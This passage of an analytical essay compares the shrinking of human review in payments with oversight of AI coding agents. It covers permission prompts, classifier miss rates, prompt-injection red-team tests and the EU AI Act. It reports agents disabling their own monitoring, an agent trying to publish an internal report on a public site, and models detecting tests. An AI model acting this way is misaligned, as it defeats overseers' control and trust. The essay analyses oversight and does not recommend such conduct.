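| Visa | Intelligent Commerce | Nearly 50 live partners; no transaction count |
| Mastercard | Agent Pay | Live transactions in several countries; no count |
| OpenAI and Stripe | Purchases inside ChatGPT | A 4 percent fee, but no volumes |
| Google | Purchases inside Search and Gemini | Named retailers, but no volumes |
| Amazon | "Buy for Me" on other shops' sites | No volumes |

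The last three rows are based on an April 2026 survey by Davidovic and Tourpe, who also observe that people typically still review and complete the purchases agents prepare. A count of "agent" transactions would therefore include many that a person approved individually.

The best available estimate of overall use comes from research that Mastercard cited in July. According to Hobart-Williams, agents made an estimated 0.4 percent of online purchases worldwide, accounting for 0.2 percent of their total value. The average agent purchase was therefore worth about half as much as the average online purchase. This may be because people trust agents with small purchases first, though it could also reflect the kinds of goods agents buy.

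From 20 February 2026, eBay's user agreement banned outside AI agents that buy autonomously for consumers, according to EMARKETER's *Mastercard Trends & Statistics*.

Visa expects automatic payment of business invoices to be among the first uses to catch on. Ashfords gives the example of an agent that pays every supplier invoice matching an approved purchase order. An employee has already chosen the goods and the price, so this is closer to a standing order than the flight was. But an invoice can match the order and still carry a thief's account number, as Studco's payments to its supposed steel supplier did.

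## Does the payments record support a prediction about AI?

The argument that human review of AI agents will go the way of human review in payments has four steps:

1. In payments, review shrank where the number of items outgrew the staff and a look cost more than it saved.
2. The same pressures act on AI agents.
3. Review can shrink even without the conditions that made this tolerable in payments.
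4. Review of agents will therefore shrink, perhaps with worse results.

This is an argument by analogy, so it could fail even if the first three steps are true. Something absent from payments might keep people reviewing AI agents' work. Someone could also accept that review will shrink but deny that this will do any harm.

### Checks that survived automation

The claim about volume and cost fits small cheques well but explains other payments less well. The average wire transfer was large enough to justify the cost of checking it, but the law let banks pay by account number and leave the loss with others, so they had little reason to check the names. Online sellers complained for years about reviewers' wages but still had people review about a fifth of orders. British banks hired staff to talk to customers about suspicious payments.

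The choice of payments also creates a selection problem. Payments make a natural comparison because we already know that much of the review disappeared, but we can't use a case chosen for its outcome to estimate how common that outcome is. For that, we would need to list the jobs that automation has reached and count the human checks that survived. Two familiar examples are enough to show that some did survive.

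An autopilot flies an airliner for most of a typical trip, but US rules still require at least two pilots on an airline flight. A long-distance airliner in the 1950s might also have carried a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer, but better equipment eventually replaced all three. The cheque formula partly explains why the second pilot stayed. Suppose a second pilot costs 300 dollars a flight, or 2 dollars for each of 150 passengers, and a crash costs 2 billion dollars, counting the lives lost. The second pilot is then worth paying for if their presence prevents one crash in about 6.7 million flights.

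But wire transfers were large too, so size can't be the whole explanation. An airline can't pass most of the loss from a crash to its customers, and the pilots' own lives are at risk. The law sets a minimum number of pilots, whereas the 1990 definition of ordinary care lets a bank's duty depend on what other banks do. Besides checking, the second pilot flies some of the trips, reads out checklists and takes over if the other pilot falls ill, so they stay in practice.

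Human review is shrinking in breast cancer screening but has not disappeared. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. In a Swedish trial of about 80,000 women, reported in 2023, software assigned most images to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. Reading work fell by 44 percent with no drop in the number of cancers found, and a person still looked at every image. About one in 200 women screened has cancer, so a radiologist finds something fairly often, whereas the clerk in the invented cheque example would have met one forgery in 10,000 cheques.

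Bad actions by AI agents seem to be rare, as forged cheques are, which makes reviewing agents' actions dull and expensive. But the worst actions could do far more damage than a forged cheque, as an airliner failure can. The payments record is therefore a better guide to what will happen to routine approvals than to what will happen to checks on the most dangerous actions.

### The pressures on people who supervise agents

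Anthropic says that programmers face "dozens or hundreds" of important security decisions a day in permission prompts. Answering 100 prompts at 20 seconds each would take 33 minutes. The agent also stands idle until it gets an answer. The programmer may need to read more than the command in the prompt. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a supervisor may also have to follow the agent's choice of tools and its exchanges with other software.

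The pressure from volume is therefore at least as strong as it was in payments. The incentive to cut review differs a little because Western Bank saved money on review and tried to charge the forgeries to its customer, whereas a programmer who stops reading prompts saves time but risks their own files. That risk is a good reason to keep reading, but many programmers have turned the prompts off anyway, and the risk should deter them even less when the files belong to an employer or a customer.

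Human review also becomes less valuable as agents improve. OpenAI ran a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from its own programmers and found that its GPT-6 Astra model received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In the cheque formula, halving the chance that an item is bad doubles the amount at which reviewing it becomes worth the cost. If real agents improved that much, some decline in review would be sensible. But OpenAI warns that models can sometimes detect tests, so the simulation may overstate the improvement.

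### What made less review tolerable in payments

A bank that stopped reading small cheques could be fairly confident about what it was risking. Five conditions helped give it that confidence, and AI agents meet most of them less well.

| Condition | Payments | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the loss | Usually the amount of the payment | No stated amount |
| Known rate of bad items | Annual counts of fraud | Mainly tests and simulations |
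| Discovery of bad items | Customers' complaints | Fast in much software, slow or uncertain elsewhere |
| Reversal | Easy for cards, hard for wires | Easy for many edits, impossible for leaks |
| Named bearer of the loss | Statutes and card rules | Contracts and unsettled law |

A forged 400-dollar cheque costs somebody about 400 dollars, but the harm from an agent's command has no stated dollar value. When Anthropic compared sessions with and without manual approval, it had to grade harm on a scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. The scale ranks harms, but a company can't use it to work out how many harms scored 7 are as bad as one scored 10.

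The company also describes how one of its own agents failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt. The harm would have depended on what was in the report, which the command might not show. With an ordinary cheque, a clerk could see the most the bank stood to lose. Payment losses were not always so limited, though, and a software failure in 1985 left the Bank of New York 30 billion dollars overdrawn.

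Banks also learned about many forgeries because customers complained. In programming, automatic tests can often reveal errors in an agent's code quickly, and Reid and colleagues describe programming as an exception for that reason. In law, by contrast, a qualified person has to judge the work. A long-range plan may have no correct answer to compare it with, and an early error makes each later step worse. Most of the evidence about supervising agents comes from programming, where mistakes are unusually easy to find. A company that gave an agent as much freedom with legal work as with code might take much longer to discover a mistake.

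A cheque payment can be reversed, but an agent's action, like a wire transfer, may not be. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for companies that build on its models, explains that the monitoring runs alongside the agent, so an action may be complete before the monitor flags it. Stopping the agent then does not undo the action. The New York Fed was in the same position with the five Bangladeshi payments it had already sent.

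The last condition matters because it gives someone a reason to care about the other four. Wire law can be harsh, but it specifies who bears the loss when a name and an account number disagree. If an agent leaks a customer's records, the loss may fall on a person who never saw the prompt and has no contract with the agent's supplier. The user's share of the loss, *s* in the formula, could then be close to zero even if the harm is large.

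Unlike a bank's cheque sorter, an AI agent may be able to alter its own supervision, a difference the table leaves out. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its agents had weakened the company's monitoring of them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A bank could estimate how often its clerks caught forgeries and assume the sorter wouldn't change that rate. A company that runs agents can't make the same assumption about its monitoring unless it keeps the monitoring somewhere the agents can't change it.

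### A threshold for actions without a price

The cheque formula needs an amount, so for an agent's action we have to replace *a* with an average. Let *H* be the average harm done by a bad action of a given kind, such as running a script. A look is worth its cost when

*s* × *p* × *d* × *H* > *c*.

*p* is the chance that the action is bad, *d* the chance that the reviewer notices, *s* the share of the harm that falls on whoever decides whether to look, and *c* the cost of looking. *H* is the average cost of a bad action, with each possible outcome weighted by its share of bad actions. The figures below are invented.

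| Result of a bad action | Share of bad actions | Cost | Contribution to *H* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quick repair | 90% | 20 dollars | 18 dollars |
| Several days' lost work | 9.9% | 2,000 dollars | 198 dollars |
| A major leak or a destroyed system | 0.1% | 5 million dollars | 5,000 dollars |

The total is 5,216 dollars. Suppose a programmer takes 15 seconds to look at each action, which costs 25 cents at 60 dollars an hour. Suppose also that one action in 10,000 is bad, that the programmer notices half of the bad ones, and that the harm falls entirely on the programmer's employer, which sets the policy. Looking is worthwhile if a bad action does more than 0.25 / (0.0001 × 0.5), or 5,000 dollars, of harm. The total is slightly above that, so looking is just worth it.

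Nearly all of *H* comes from the rarest outcome, a major disaster. If disasters made up 0.01 percent of bad actions instead of 0.1 percent, *H* would fall to about 718 dollars and human review would clearly not be worth the time. But even at the higher rate, a disaster happens only once in ten million actions, so a company would have to record tens of millions of actions to tell which rate was right. Agents and their tasks would probably have changed by then. The company would therefore have to guess the rate, which a bank choosing a limit for cheques never had to do.

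The average also counts one loss of 5 million dollars the same as 250,000 losses of 20 dollars. A large company might accept that, but a single 5 million dollar loss could bankrupt a small one, so a small company has reason to be more cautious than the formula implies.

The threshold also depends on how many bad actions the reviewer catches. If programmers noticed only 13.6 percent of them, as Anthropic's testers did, the threshold would rise to about 18,400 dollars. It would rise much further if software had already checked the action, because a human reviewer then helps only when the software misses a bad action. In the same experiment, the classifier missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused about 5 percent of those it missed. At those rates, adding human review would be worthwhile only for actions whose average harm, when bad, exceeded about 440,000 dollars.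 If a careful reviewer caught half of the classifier's misses, the threshold would fall to about 45,000 dollars.

This is a fairly strong argument against routine prompts and a fairly good one for keeping human approval of a few very dangerous actions. It also suggests a cheaper protection, which is to keep the agent away from the company's live systems and secrets. The 5-million-dollar outcome then can't happen, so *H* drops to 216 dollars and nobody needs to review the agent's actions.

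### Who checks the automatic checker

People who welcome the decline of human review can argue that a tired person approving a hundred commands was never much protection, and the tester experiment supports them. On this view, the right comparison is card payments, where computers replaced the telephone clerk and also checked the small purchases the clerk had never seen.

Anthropic also commissioned a test of attacks that hide instructions in a web page or file to make the agent do harm. The testing company, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against the three Claude models running in auto mode. But fewer than one attack in a thousand succeeded even with the permission checks turned off, because the models themselves resisted the attacks. The test therefore shows that the models and the checker together were safe against these scenarios, but it shows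 very little about what the checker contributed.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran a better test of the checker. In a two-week pilot, it inserted artificial attacks into records of real programming work and told Anthropic which ones had got through. Anthropic improved the checker, and Apollo then tried attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The improved checker caught about half of the attacks that the old version would have missed, but missed about 2 percent of those that the old version would have caught. Overall, the share of attacks missed fell from 12 to 7 percent.

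This is the planted-item test applied to software. It suits software well because boredom doesn't affect a classifier, but it covers only the kinds of attack the testers think of. Anthropic says the 7 percent figure should not be taken as the rate for real use. To measure that rate, someone would have to read actions the classifier had allowed. If one action in 10,000 is harmful and the classifier misses 11 percent of those, a reader would have to go through about 91,000 allowed actions to find one harmful action, at a cost of nearly 23,000 dollars. Few customers will do that, so most will have to trust the supplier's figures.

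The supplier may also be relying on software. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a statement of research priorities from a conference in Singapore, write that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI within their own companies, including in safety tests. They warn that the people in charge may struggle to understand and verify this system of oversight. If the agent, the classifier and the software that tests the classifier all make the same mistake, another layer that shares it won't catch the mistake either, just as the third approval at Citibank didn't. We don't yet know whether these systems do share mistakes, and that matters more than how well each one scores alone.

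Suppliers have not told customers to stop human review. OpenAI says in its monitoring guide that the system can miss problems and that customers should keep human approval for consequential actions. Customers must therefore decide which actions are consequential, which requires them to estimate *H*.

### Five predictions

If review of agents follows the course it took in payments, we should see certain things happen and not see others.

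| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Small actions escape review first | Exemptions that pay no attention to possible harm |
| Users widen exemptions before official policy does | Employers or suppliers loosening rules that users had kept |
| Suppliers change the default once an automatic checker scores better | A supplier that keeps the prompts anyway, or drops them without a better checker |
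| Legal standards then accept the practice | Regulators enforcing a duty that automatic checking can't meet |
| Human checks return where operators bear the losses | Operators that bear losses without adding checks, or add checks without bearing losses |

The first three describe things that had largely happened in Claude Code by August 2026. A prediction written after the events is bound to fit them, so the fit is weak support. Evidence from other companies' products, or from later years, would be a better test.

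The evidence on small actions is mixed. Claude Code's own settings broadly match the prediction, if "small" means easy to undo, because the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without approval. Many of its users have allowed much more. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule exempting some shell commands from approval. Five percent had exempted every command, and another 43 percent had exempted a program such as Python, which can run almost any instruction the agent writes. If these percentages are all shares of the same users, as they seem to be, nearly everyone who wrote a rule exempted almost everything. That looks more like a bank abolishing its limit than raising it from 1,000 to 5,000 dollars. Some users may not have realised how much they were allowing.

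Users clearly moved before the supplier did. The share with such rules was already growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks before Anthropic changed the default in August. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because tiresome prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. Shops in the 1960s had bypassed checks in much the same way, by writing down old approval codes. But employers sometimes move before their employees do. Garner Health, another customer, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees, some of whom had presumably been content with the prompts.

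Anthropic published its test results and changed the default in the same announcement, which fits the prediction about suppliers but doesn't prove that the results caused the change. The company also wanted agents to work for longer without interruption, and might have switched even if the classifier had only equalled the testers. OpenAI offers automatic review in its programming tool, Codex, but 5.83 percent of attacks succeeded against it in the Trajectory Labs test. Anthropic paid for that comparison, and OpenAI released a new version soon afterwards. If a supplier with a weak checker removes its approval prompts anyway, competition will explain the decision better than safety scores.

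### The European duty of human oversight

American cheque law began allowing banks to leave signatures unread in 1990, after banks had stopped reading them. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the nearest thing to a legal standard for reviewing AI systems, had not been relaxed in a similar way by the end of 2026.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that assesses people's creditworthiness. INNOQ's *Article 14* reproduces the requirement that makers design these systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. Under the details reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the people in charge must be able to interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, stop the system safely, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. A compliance guide, *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*,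 adds that organisations using these systems must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. For certain systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, a rule similar to the one for airline pilots.

These duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply to stand-alone systems from August 2026, but an amending regulation moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain products that other EU laws already regulate. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July, and that the European Commission originally wanted the start date to depend on whether the supporting rules were ready. The duties remain in the amended text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article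 14*.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European bodies responsible for them missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timetable, *AI Act* (2025). When the timetable was last updated, in October 2026, they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels has only gained time. She regrets that the substance of the Act has survived, because she thinks its requirements for high-risk systems are excessive. For the prediction, the survival of the substance means that Europe has postponed the duty without weakening it.

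The standards could still weaken the EU AI Act's requirement for human oversight. The Act presumes that a system that conforms to the standards meets its requirements, so much depends on how they define effective oversight. If an automatic checker, a stop button and a trained employee who rarely looks are enough to conform, European law will have accepted that practice without a change to Article 14. The meaning of "ordinary care" in payments law similarly came from what banks generally did. If the standards instead required companies to plant errors and measure how many their reviewers caught, that would be strong evidence against the prediction. Mitchell and colleagues say that existing frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but contain little about whether they realistically can.

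Article 14 also will not cover most of the activity described so far. An agent that edits code on a programmer's laptop is not normally a high-risk system, so its supplier can change the default without breaking the Act. The prediction could therefore hold for programming agents but not for software that decides who gets a loan.

### Checks that companies added themselves

British banks added reviewers and delays when the law made them refund victims of scams. AI companies face no comparable rule, but they bear some of the losses when agents go wrong inside their own systems. OpenAI added checks in 2026 after its models misbehaved. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath that the company had paused training of its Astra model for two weeks and was holding back a larger model until it had new safeguards. OpenAI also says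 that failures by an internal model that could work alone for long periods led the company to write new tests, monitor the model's actions as a sequence and give users more control before restoring limited access.

This loosely fits the prediction. The company had a direct interest in stopping such failures, but customers, employees and governments were also watching it. Much of what it added was automatic monitoring, as was also true of British banks.

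Anthropic's waiting period is harder to fit. In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), proposed a law with five elements, including risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators who would work inside AI companies with roughly the access of an employee. Another element would require a company to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in this way.

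No law required the waiting period, and the harm it is meant to prevent would fall mostly on people outside the company. Judging by the payments record, Anthropic had little reason to adopt it. Its adoption therefore counts against the strict version of the prediction, in which checks return only where operators bear the losses. Amodei says responsible practices attract recruits and customers, which pushes other companies to copy them. He also accepts that competition can discourage such practices.

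The check would cause little delay, which makes it weaker evidence. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a 14-day wait, if applied throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. He calls the shorter wait non-negligible and useful practice, but wants a longer one. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) thinks 14 days is hopelessly inadequate and that development should stop.

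A wait counts as human review only if people use it to examine the model. British banks may hold a payment for four days, and the delay is useful because somebody phones the customer. Two weeks is a short time to study a system whose faults may take months to appear, but it gives the evaluators, whom Anthropic has already begun to work with, a chance to find a problem before the model influences its successors.

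The closest precedent in payments is the voluntary refund code that many British banks signed before 2024. Its members refunded a much larger share of their customers' losses than other firms did, and the gap closed only when refunds became compulsory. Anthropic's experiment is also voluntary, so Anthropic can end it at any time and its rivals need not start one. If Anthropic keeps the wait while a competitor is ahead, that will be better evidence that companies add checks without a legal duty.
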